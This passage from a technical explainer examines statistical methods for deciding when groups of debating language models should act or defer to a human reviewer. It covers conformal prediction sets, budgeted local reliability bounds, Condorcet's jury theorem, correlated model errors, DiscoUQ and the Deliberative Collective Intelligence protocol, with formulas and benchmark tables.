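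Anytime-valid statistics, like those used for repeated sampling, are another option. One is the e-process, which *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) compares to the wealth of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. For debates, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, which shares several authors with Conformal Social Choice, offers a guarantee designed for adaptive stopping.

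### Comparison with simple thresholds

A designer could skip the lists and defer whenever the group isn't confident enough. Wang and colleagues tested three such rules. One acts if the highest pooled probability is at least 0.95. The other two use a cutoff chosen on the calibration set, one for that probability and the other for the entropy of the pooled probabilities. Each cutoff is chosen to automate as many questions as possible while keeping accuracy at 95% or more. The table shows what each method flagged after the last round.

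| | Wrong agreements flagged | Correct agreements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Social Choice | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Fixed cutoff of 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Calibrated probability cutoff | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Calibrated entropy cutoff | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The fixed cutoff does almost as well and needs no calibration set. Conformal Social Choice flagged about 15 more errors, but also roughly 175 more correct agreements. In mathematics, the fixed cutoff flagged 21 of the 35 wrong agreements and about 40 correct ones, while Conformal Social Choice flagged four of each. Someone worried about errors in mathematics would probably prefer the fixed cutoff.

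Each method works better in some subjects than in others. On health questions, the entropy cutoff flagged every wrong agreement but also 97.0% of the correct ones, while Conformal Social Choice flagged 88.1% of the wrong agreements and 69.3% of the correct ones. In chemistry, one calibrated cutoff missed a third of the wrong agreements and the other missed more, while Conformal Social Choice missed fewer than a fifth. The fixed cutoff was also competitive in chemistry, where it flagged 49 of the 63 wrong agreements, compared with 52 for Conformal Social Choice, and about 40 fewer correct ones.

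### What the reviewer receives

The conformal method's remaining advantages over a simple cutoff are its coverage guarantee and the list of still-plausible answers it gives the reviewer. With a cutoff, the reviewer learns only that the group wasn't confident enough.

The list is particularly useful when the whole group is wrong, because the agents' own answers then give the reviewer no hint of the right one. The published figures don't include how often the list contained the correct answer in these cases, but the overall number of misses implies that it did in at least about 370 of the 480 wrong agreements that the method flagged. Many of those lists were long, however, so a lawyer reviewing one might still have to choose among seven of ten options.

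Wang and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers make better decisions with the lists, but there is some evidence from other settings. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 paid participants each did one of three tasks, such as naming the object in an image, with a conformal list, a fixed-length list, or no list. On all three tasks, people with conformal lists were more accurate than those with fixed-length lists, even though both kinds contained the correct answer equally often. The conformal lists were shorter on average, and their length also showed how uncertain the model was.

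A list doesn't show how to choose among its members, though. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision maker to use such a list is not fully defined. In the three-agent example, "A or B" leaves out the close split and agent 3's warning about an allergy. The system could also pass on the pooled probabilities and the agents' reasons, but the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that either is correct.

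The method also needs a fixed set of options, and all of its tests used multiple-choice questions. For an open question, the system would first have to generate candidate answers, and its list would miss the correct answer if no agent proposed it. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by adding "Can't Answer" to the list if the model is still uncertain after the last turn. Under their guarantee, that entry counts as correct when none of the sampled answers is right.

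## Budgeted act-or-defer: a declared limit on wrong actions

Conformal Social Choice guarantees coverage at a round chosen in advance, which limits wrong actions only indirectly. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and three colleagues instead have the operator declare a budget, the largest acceptable probability that the system acts on an incorrect answer. Deferring never counts against the budget, and the system may act after any round.

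The agents and maximum debate length are the same as in the main test of Conformal Social Choice, but the opening answers now count as round one, making four rounds in all. If the system hasn't acted by the end of the fourth, it defers, so every debate ends.

### Looking up similar debates

The system needs a database of past debates on questions with known answers. It describes the state of a debate with two numbers, the highest pooled probability and its lead over the second highest. In the earlier example with three agents, these were 0.47 and about 0.03. After each round, the system does the following:

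1. It finds the 128, 256 and 512 past debates that were in the most similar state after the same round.
2. For each of these three groups, it calculates how often the leading answer was correct.
3. It subtracts an allowance for dissimilarity, because the neighbours' states are close to the new one but not identical.
4. It subtracts a sampling allowance, because a limited number of debates may have gone well by luck.
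5. It acts if the highest of the three results reaches a threshold. Otherwise the debate continues or, after round four, the system defers.

In symbols, the local reliability bound after round $t$ is

$$L_t = \max_{k}\left[\hat q_{t,k} - b_{t,k} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(Tm/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right].$$

Here $\hat q_{t,k}$ is the success rate among the $k$ nearest debates and $b_{t,k}$ is the dissimilarity allowance. The square-root term is the sampling allowance, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $m$ is the number of neighbourhood sizes, and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance that at least one bound is too high.

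Suppose the leading answer was correct in 500 of the 512 nearest debates, or 97.7%. Subtracting a dissimilarity allowance of 0.03 and a sampling allowance of 0.076 gives a lower bound of 0.87. The system would act at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.90.

To set the dissimilarity allowance, Wang's team reserve a fifth of the calibration questions and fit a smooth curve that predicts success from the state. The allowance is the largest difference in predicted success between any two reserved debates that are no further apart than the new debate is from its farthest neighbour.

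### How the budget sets the threshold

The budget $\beta$ has three parts:

$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$$

- **Calibration failure** ($\delta$, set to 3%) is the chance that the past debates make some state look more reliable than it is.
- **Remaining action risk** ($\alpha$) is the error rate the system tolerates in a state where it acts. The threshold is $1-\alpha$.
- **Information lost in summarizing** ($\varepsilon$, set to 2%) allows for debates that are less reliable than others in the same state.

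A budget of 15% therefore leaves 10% for $\alpha$ and sets the threshold at 0.90.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to rise above its expected value. Four rounds and three neighbourhood sizes give 12 bounds per question. Each has at most a 0.25% chance of being too high, so the chance that any of them is too high is at most 3%. Because this limit covers every round, the system may act as soon as one bound clears the threshold. If all the bounds hold, an answer it acts on is wrong with probability at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, and adding the 3% gives $\beta$.

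Like the limit implied by coverage, this one applies to all questions, including those the system defers. Among the questions on which it acts, the error rate can be higher:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{act}) \leq \alpha + \varepsilon + \frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{act})}$$

### Why small budgets never lead to action

With 512 neighbours, the sampling allowance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4 \times 3/0.03)}{2 \times 512}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.99}{1024}} \approx 0.076.$$

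Even if all 512 past debates ended in a correct answer and were in exactly the same state, the bound would be only about 0.92. The remaining action risk must therefore be at least 7.6%, and the other two parts add 5%, so no budget below roughly 13% can lead to action.

| Neighbours | Sampling allowance | Highest possible bound | Smallest workable budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.153 | 0.847 | 20.3% |
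| 256 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 15.8% |
| 512 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 12.6% |

The experiments fit this calculation. On MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the system acted on some questions at a threshold of 0.91 and on none at 0.93. (An appendix lists typical sampling allowances of 0.05 to 0.06 for three benchmarks, which the formula can't produce with these settings.)

More neighbours would lower the minimum, but a 10% budget would require about 1,200 past debates with a perfect record. Larger neighbourhoods also include less similar debates. On MMLU-Pro, the median dissimilarity allowance rose from 0.054 with 128 neighbours to 0.120 with 512. On BBH, 512 neighbours make up more than half of the roughly 960 debates in the database, so the bound is hardly local.

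A tighter inequality would help more. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little results vary when nearly all of them are correct. The empirical Bernstein inequality does, and its margin for a perfect record of 512 would be only about 0.03, which lowers the smallest workable budget to about 8%. Wang's team mention this option but keep Hoeffding for simplicity and expect only a modest gain. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a larger gain in tests of single models on tasks such as extracting names from text. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target, switching from Hoeffding to Bernstein raised the number certified at strict targets from 51 to 72.

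### Results on six benchmarks

Half of each benchmark's questions served for calibration and half for testing, and the results are averages over ten random splits. MuSR tests reasoning, and ARC contains science questions. The second column shows how often the group would be wrong if it always answered after the final round.

| | Final-round error | Budget | Automated | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions | Average rounds |
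|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% | 2.2 |
| BBH | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% | 3.5 |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% | 3.1 |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% | 3.8 |

The selection is useful on MMLU-Pro. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would act on 711 and get 44 wrong, while always answering would produce 157 errors. A person would have to review the other 289. There is room for improvement, though. Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share of questions that any method must defer to bring an error rate $\mu$ down to a target $r$ among the answers it acts on:

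$$\frac{\mu - r}{1 - r}$$

By this formula, a selector that recognized every error could match the system's accuracy by deferring about 10% of the MMLU-Pro questions instead of 29%.

Acting early saves model calls with little loss of accuracy. A version that always waits for round four automated the same 84.4% of BBH questions with the same accuracy but used more than twice as many rounds.

Certification is weak on GPQA and MuSR. A GPQA budget of 77% sets the threshold at 0.28, barely above the 0.25 probability of guessing a four-option question correctly. On MuSR, the system acted in only two of the ten splits. Wang's team treat both benchmarks as stress tests and say that such large budgets are not safe to deploy. GPQA also has very little data. Its 546 questions leave about 220 past debates to search, and two of the three neighbourhood sizes are larger than that.

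### What 9–12% of the budget means

The system used only 9–12% of its budget for wrong actions on the four larger benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, for example, it acted wrongly on 4.4% of questions, which is 12% of its 38% budget.

This figure largely results from how Wang's team chose the budgets. They set each one by multiplying the final-round error by a number between 0.25 and 5. For each benchmark, they chose the multiplier that automated the most questions while using at most 10% of the budget on held-out training data. Usage near 10% on the test questions shows that the chosen multipliers generalized, but not that the system is ten times safer than required.

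The paper calls the multiplier the fraction of the final-round error the user is willing to accept, but the average multipliers range from 1.3 to 4.4. All six budgets therefore allow more errors than the group would make with no safeguard, by always answering after the final round. On ARC, always answering would have produced errors on 5% of questions, well within the budget of 22%.

Other methods used 18–82% of the same budgets, which is no less safe by the operator's own standard. Most were designed to automate as many questions as possible within the budget, and these budgets allowed them to automate nearly everything.

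Wang's team defend relative budgets on the grounds that the strictness of an absolute budget depends on the task. An absolute budget of 10% is loose on ARC, where the group is wrong 5% of the time, and strict on MuSR, where it is wrong 34% of the time. Relative budgets are therefore useful for comparing benchmarks, but they are a poor guide to how much harm an operator should accept, because a wrong action doesn't become more tolerable when the models find the task harder.

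When the team applied the MMLU-Pro multiplier to each subject separately, law got a budget of 80% and mathematics got 14%. The system then automated 74.3% of law questions, with 73.0% accuracy, but no mathematics questions, although the group does much better in mathematics. Conformal Social Choice instead automated nearly all of mathematics but little of law. One BBH task got a budget of 119%, which is impossible for a probability. With a single budget for all of MMLU-Pro, accuracy when acting was more even across subjects, from 91.5% to 96.8%.

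The team also ran more informative tests, which used the same absolute budget for every benchmark. The table gives the share of questions automated, followed by the accuracy on those questions.

| Budget | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 15% | 29.8%, 98.0% | 74.9%, 98.5% | None | None |
| 20% | 48.8%, 96.8% | 80.3%, 97.5% | 74.4%, 96.9% | None |
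| 30% | 64.1%, 95.2% | 84.0%, 96.7% | 97.3%, 96.1% | 22.2%, 89.5% |

Wrong actions never exceeded the budget, and the system never acted on GPQA or MuSR. The most convincing result is on MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, because always answering would have slightly exceeded it. The system acted wrongly on only 0.6% of questions there, but it deferred on 70%. On BBH and ARC, the final-round error is already below 13%, the smallest budget that lets the system act, so always answering would also stay within any budget that allows action.

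A simpler method, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), can work with smaller budgets. It uses the loosest cutoff for which the calibration errors, plus one extra, stay within the budget. With about 1,300 calibration questions from ARC and an error rate near 4.5%, this calculation gives 4.6%. That is within a 10% budget, so conformal risk control would let the group answer every ARC question after the final round, while the local method answers none at the same budget.

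Conformal risk control requires exchangeable questions and a loss that never rises as the cutoff becomes stricter. The loss meets this condition if the system can act only at one fixed round. If it can act at several, a stricter cutoff might make it skip a correct answer in round two and act on a wrong one in round three. The local method doesn't have this problem. It also avoids acting in states with a poor record, even when the average over all states is within the budget. But it needs larger budgets and stronger assumptions.

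### A tuned threshold does as well

Wang's team also compared their method with a simple cutoff on the highest pooled probability, tuned to automate about the same share of questions. The two methods had nearly identical accuracy on the questions they acted on.

| | Local bound | Tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| BBH | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| ARC | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| LogiQA | 88.9% | 88.5% |

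A classifier trained on several features of the debate also came within 0.3 points on three benchmarks and was 1.6 points better on LogiQA.

This is unsurprising because the local method relies mostly on the same signal. When the team described each debate only by its highest pooled probability, leaving out the lead, automation on MMLU-Pro at a 15% budget was 30.7%, compared with 29.8% for the full method. If only that probability matters, looking up past debates mainly serves to find a cutoff for it.

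In their ICML 2026 abstract, Wang's team say that beating tuned thresholds is not their goal. They argue that their method turns a declared budget into a decision rule before deployment, whereas a tuned threshold needs a separate search for each task. The tuned thresholds did benefit from knowing how many questions the local method automated. But in the main experiment, the local method also needed a search for each task, over 20 possible multipliers. The method's advantage is clearer when an operator has a fixed budget in mind, though even then the budget poorly predicts the actual error rate.

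### Assumptions that data can't confirm

The guarantee assumes that the dissimilarity allowance is large enough. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when no exact state has a positive probability of recurring. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that without one, a confidence interval for a local success rate can't keep shrinking towards a single value as the data grow.

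To see why, suppose the group has a 50% chance of being right in every state. If no state occurs twice, the data look just like data from a world where each state always leads to a right answer or always to a wrong one, with the two kinds finely mixed. An interval that is valid in both worlds can't narrow to 50%. Past debates are informative only if similar states have similar success rates. (States may repeat exactly if agents state round numbers, in which case Barber's result doesn't apply.)

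The allowance may be too small because it comes from a fitted curve, which can smooth over a sudden drop in reliability. In an appendix, Wang's team derive a condition that would ensure a large enough allowance, but it holds only if two nonnegative errors are both zero. They also doubled the allowance and found that automation fell by only one to three percentage points. They conclude that the original allowance was larger than necessary, but the test shows only that the decisions aren't sensitive to the allowance. If the estimate is close to zero where the system acts, doubling it changes little, even if the true value is much larger.

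Removing the allowance altogether does change the results. Without it, the system automated 84.3% of MMLU-Pro questions with 90.4% accuracy and answered every GPQA question in the first round with 60.5% accuracy.

The other assumption concerns the information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers, its pooled probability and its lead. Both numbers can be the same for a debate in which the agents checked the answer independently and one in which they copied a mistake. The paper assumes that, in states reliable enough for the system to act, no debate's chance of being right is more than two percentage points below the average for its state.

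Taken literally, this assumption can't hold on exam questions if the system ever acts on a wrong answer. It refers to the chance of being right given the full transcript. Once the transcript identifies a question with one correct answer, that chance is either 0 or 1, so a confident error far exceeds the two-point limit.

The decision to act depends only on the states, so the proof can use a weaker assumption, that debates reaching a state without having triggered action earlier are nearly as reliable as all debates in that state. The debates that hadn't triggered action may be less reliable, because questions that didn't qualify in earlier rounds may be harder. A system that acts only after round four wouldn't need this assumption.

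The team's check on the lost information is limited. It compares predictions from the two numbers with predictions from four. The added numbers are the pool's entropy and the second-highest pooled probability, which is the highest minus the lead. Neither contains information about the agents' arguments. The team say their checks are meant to detect obvious failures and don't prove that the assumptions hold.

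The paper accounts for failed assumptions by adding the probability that each one fails to the limit on wrong actions. If the dissimilarity allowance had a 5% chance of being too small, a 15% budget would guarantee only a 20% limit. This shows how a failure affects the guarantee, but nobody knows the probabilities to add.

### When the questions change

The method also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. In Kotte's experiments, thresholds transferred to a different dataset failed to meet the error target in 14 of the 16 cases where the model's error rate without deferral was above the target.

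*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for a single model whose questions and training change during use. In the paper's example, a hospital allows at most 5% of the answers it releases to fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. This budget is a share of the released answers, not of all questions.

For each confidence cutoff, the method runs an e-process, the kind of running bet used in anytime-valid statistics, on the errors among answers that pass the cutoff. It applies the loosest cutoff for which the evidence of safety is strong enough. With high probability, the error rate among released answers then never exceeds the limit by more than an allowance for drift plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. This guarantee assumes, among other things, that the confidence score ranks answers correctly and that reliability doesn't change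 too quickly. The method also requires an automatic check on the model's outputs, which a group debating an open question would rarely have.

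## What a split among models says about the answer

If seven models answer a question separately and five agree, a system can report the majority answer with 71% confidence, which is that answer's share of the votes. The models don't have to state probabilities, and the system doesn't need a database of past debates. How well vote share measures confidence depends on how accurate the models are and whether they make the same mistakes.

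### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right and that the voters are independent, so one voter's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. The chance that the majority is correct then rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only) and approaches 1.

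Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, look at the same vote from the side of a user, who sees the answers but doesn't know which is correct. Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes disagreement more likely. A panel of $n$ advisers is unanimous only if all are right or all are wrong, so the chance of at least one dissenter is

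$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

The table gives the results for seven advisers.

| Accuracy of each adviser | Correct majority | At least one dissenter | At least two votes on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 52.2% | 15.0% |

Sasahara and colleagues reserve the term "visible dissent" for the last column, because a lone dissenter may just have made a mistake. If lone dissenters count too, a user who consults seven advisers with 90% accuracy will see disagreement on more than half of all questions, although the majority is almost never wrong.

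### Why the lines cross at 80%

As the panel grows, a correct majority and some dissent both become nearly certain. Which does so faster depends on how quickly the probability of having no correct majority falls compared with the probability of unanimity.

A large majority that fails usually fails narrowly, with about half of the advisers wrong. There are roughly $2^n$ ways to choose which half, and each has probability $p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$. The chance of a wrong majority therefore shrinks roughly as $(4p(1-p))^{n/2}$. The chance of unanimity shrinks as $p^n$, since the case where everyone is wrong soon becomes negligible. The two rates are equal when

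$$4p(1-p) = p^2, \quad\text{so}\quad 4(1-p) = p \quad\text{and}\quad p = 0.8.$$

At 70% accuracy, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 0.92 and the chance of unanimity by 0.70. Unanimity becomes unlikely faster, so dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. If one dissenter counts as a split, dissent is already more likely with seven advisers. If a split needs at least two votes on each side, dissent becomes more likely at 14 advisers. At 90% accuracy, the factors are 0.60 for a wrong majority and 0.90 for unanimity, and a correct majority stays more likely than dissent however large the panel is. The two factors are equal at 80% accuracy, and this threshold is the same under both definitions of dissent.

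A panel below that threshold can be divided and still be right, and its majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows.

### Dissent and the size of the lead

In this model, the mere fact of dissent is almost uninformative. With seven advisers at 70% accuracy, learning that somebody disagreed lowers the chance of a correct majority only from 87.4% to 86.3%. The size of the majority's lead says much more. If it leads by $d$ votes, the chance that it is right is

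$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}.$$

| Vote | How often it occurs | Vote share | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 32.4% | 57% | 70.0% |
| 5 to 2 | 34.3% | 71% | 92.7% |
| 6 to 1 | 25.1% | 86% | 98.6% |
| 7 to 0 | 8.3% | 100% | 99.7% |

Vote share is therefore the wrong measure of confidence, even under ideal conditions. A 5 to 2 vote justifies far more than 71% confidence here. An 8 to 6 vote and a 2 to 0 vote both have a lead of two, so each majority is right 84.5% of the time, although their vote shares are 57% and 100%.

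These figures assume that every question is equally hard. Sasahara and colleagues also consider 14 advisers who have 51% accuracy on half of the questions and 89% on the rest. At least two advisers dissent on 99.8% of the harder questions and 46.6% of the easier ones, so about two thirds of the splits fall on the harder questions, where the majority is right only 53% of the time. In practice, a split can therefore be a useful sign that a question is hard.

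A split among the advisers can't reveal that a question misleads most of them. If each adviser has a 30% chance of being right, the panel splits exactly as often as it would if each had a 70% chance, but the majority is wrong 87% of the time.

### When models share errors

Keeping advisers apart is not enough to make their judgments independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. The same risk applies to language models because they learn from overlapping text.

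Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\rho = 0.391$. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

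At this correlation, no number of models would be worth more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the "right" label was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the pairs were those people disagreed on most. But the effective number of votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

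Shared errors make dissent rarer and agreement less trustworthy. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers, each with 70% accuracy. When the advisers' errors were strongly correlated rather than independent, the share of questions with at least two votes on each side fell from 95% to 63%, and unanimous wrong answers rose from one question in 20 million to one in 66.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice would produce a match a third of the time, but that baseline is low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The stronger evidence is that accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*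 (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick the correct answer.

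Agreement is still valuable on some tasks. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different families answer separately. The four never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 AIME problems, but they did on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The answer format partly explains this difference. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers are less likely to match than on multiple-choice questions. But the format can't explain everything, because GPQA has fewer options than MMLU-Pro and still produced fewer unanimous errors.

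Repeated answers from one model are a weaker signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered each question 50 times. In 77% of the GPQA tests, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The samples can be independent, as Condorcet requires, but the competence assumption fails. If a model usually gets a question wrong, more samples only make its wrong majority larger.

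### DiscoUQ: reading the dissenters' reasons

A vote count also doesn't distinguish minorities that are right from those that are wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates on 1,754 questions, and the agents split two to one on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). A system that could identify these cases could reject the majority's answer in them.

Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, tries to do this by examining the agents' arguments. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answer each question without seeing one another's responses. Their prompts assign them different roles: an analytical reasoner, a devil's advocate, a specialist in factual knowledge, an intuitive responder and a systematic verifier. If they disagree, the same model reads all five responses and rates the disagreement on six features:

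- how far the majority and minority rely on the same evidence
- how much new information the minority introduces
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides diverge early, midway or only at the conclusion

In the earlier example of two treatments, agent 3 was outvoted but had noticed an allergy. A vote count would leave out the allergy, but DiscoUQ should give agent 3's dissent a high score for new information.

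The system combines the ratings with the vote share through logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a probability:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_9x_9)}}$$

The nine inputs $x_j$ are the vote share, the five numerical ratings and three yes-or-no indicators for the point of divergence. Questions with known answers determine the weights $w_j$. Suppose the rest of the sum comes to 0.4 for a 3 to 2 vote, and the minority's argument strength has a weight of −1.5. A weak argument, rated 0.1, lowers the sum to 0.25 and gives the majority a 56% chance of being right. A strong one, rated 0.9, lowers it to −0.95 and the chance to 28%. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one DiscoUQ uses.)

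### How much the reasons add

Jiang tested DiscoUQ on 2,750 questions from four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. In the table, discrimination is the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lower calibration error is better.

| | Discrimination, vote share | Discrimination, DiscoUQ | Calibration error, vote share | Calibration error, DiscoUQ |
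|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| MMLU (three subjects) | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| ARC | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.089 | 0.024 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.084 | 0.036 |

DiscoUQ is better at telling right answers from wrong ones on three benchmarks and is better calibrated on three. Its loss on ARC means little because the group answered 96% of the 500 questions correctly, leaving only about 20 errors to detect. On MMLU, DiscoUQ could answer 65.6% of the questions while staying at least 95% accurate, compared with 40.4% for vote share.

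The better calibration probably has little to do with the agents' reasons. Jiang also built a version that measures only how similar the five texts are in meaning, using numerical representations of them. It discriminated about as well as vote share (0.773 against 0.770), but its calibration error was 0.040, almost as low as the main version's. Jiang trained both versions on questions with known answers but used vote share unadjusted. Fitting vote share to the same answers might have removed much of its calibration error too.

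The gain in discrimination is better evidence that the ratings help, though not necessarily the ratings of the arguments. On StrategyQA, the most useful rating was how certain the majority sounded. Leaving it out lowered discrimination from 0.706 to 0.683, and no other single omission that Jiang lists lowered it by more than 0.007. Jiang argues that the majority is usually right when both sides share evidence and diverge late, and less reliable when the minority brings strong new evidence. The StrategyQA figures support this only weakly. Among closely divided votes, the majority was right in 60.3% of 116 cases with shared evidence and late divergence, and in 25.0% of only eight cases with little shared evidence.

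A model that reads the arguments can also produce a better answer, which DiscoUQ doesn't do. Jiang's strongest comparison method has a model read all five responses, choose its own answer and state its confidence. On closely divided votes, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than DiscoUQ (0.736 against 0.711), and on MMLU it could answer 91.2% of the questions at 95% accuracy. Its confidence was less well calibrated than DiscoUQ's, with an average error of 0.098.

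### One model in five roles

The devil's advocate and the verifier have different instructions but the same knowledge. To test how much difference roles make, Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, prompted three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert and had them debate whether a text supported a claim. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the pair and the benchmark. Ji then tried seven rewritten sets of prompts, and the answers to 49 of 120 test questions were wrong under the original set and all seven rewrites.

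Jiang's own test of mixed teams supports this. Replacing two of the five Qwen agents with Llama 3.1 8B reduced disagreement on TruthfulQA but raised the discrimination of plain vote share from 0.798 to 0.881, above the 0.867 that DiscoUQ achieved with five Qwen agents. Reading the agents' reasons as well raised it slightly further, to 0.904. On StrategyQA, the mixed team narrowed DiscoUQ's lead over vote share from 0.059 to 0.012. Adding a different model can therefore improve discrimination as much as analyzing the reasons given by copies of one model.

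The model that produces the ratings may mistake a plausible argument for a sound one. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 judge models incorrect answers with and without explanations. Ordinary plausible explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate by about 13 percentage points, roughly as much as deliberately persuasive ones did. A dissenting model that argues well for a wrong answer could therefore lower DiscoUQ's confidence in a correct majority answer.

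DiscoUQ is least useful when all the models agree, as they did on about 41% of the questions. It then fills in default ratings without analyzing the arguments. Discussion produced unanimous errors in Conformal Social Choice, but such errors are common enough to matter even without discussion. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers per question from a small model on MedQA, a medical exam. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%).

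They test the agreement by measuring whether the eight explanations support one another, and by retrieving evidence against the shared answer and asking the model again. Across their experiments, 14.0–26.5% of wrong agreements flipped when challenged, compared with 3.3–5.5% of correct ones, so most shared errors remained. With a threshold set on known questions, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, down from 13.4%.

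## Deliberative Collective Intelligence: a forced decision with a minority report

DiscoUQ analyses the minority's reasons but reduces them to a single probability, whereas Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), designed by Prakash, passes them on to the reader. Four agents discuss an open-ended question, such as how to design a software system, for at most two rounds. If they haven't converged by then, a fixed procedure forces a decision. Either way, the output is supposed to include a minority report with the dissenters' reasons.

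### Four roles and a list of tensions

The agents are copies of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different prompts:

- **The Framer** works out what the problem is and which questions need answers.
- **The Explorer** suggests unusual options.
- **The Challenger** looks for hidden assumptions, weak logic and risks.
- **The Integrator** combines the group's ideas into a common direction.

The prompts only shift what each agent tends to do, so the Challenger can still suggest an option. Every contribution must carry one of 14 labels. For example, an agent can *propose* an option, *challenge* a claim, *ground* a point in evidence, *bridge* two positions or *update* its own view. The agent also states the contribution's purpose, such as testing an assumption. The labels let a program collect all the challenges to an option without interpreting free text. If a contribution doesn't fit the format,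 the system rejects it and prompts the agent again.

The agents also share a structured document. One of its six sections lists open tensions, along with the conflicting positions, the evidence for each and what would settle the matter. In Prakash's worked example, a company with four engineers and three months wants a system that processes 100,000 events per second, delivers each event exactly once and keeps a complete audit trail. The agents record two tensions, one between correctness and feasibility, and the other between the elegance of an unalterable ledger and the risk of trying to build one.

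### From private proposals to a score

A session goes through these stages:

1. **Private proposals.** Each agent submits its ideas, concerns and confidence before seeing anyone else's.
2. **Grouping.** The system merges duplicates and keeps at most five options.
3. **Challenge.** The agents add support, objections and evidence for each option. They can introduce a new option only in the first of the two rounds, and only if it is clearly different, backed by evidence and plausibly better.
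4. **Compression.** The agents revise, merge or discard options until at most three finalists remain.
5. **Scoring.** Each agent scores the finalists on a set of criteria.
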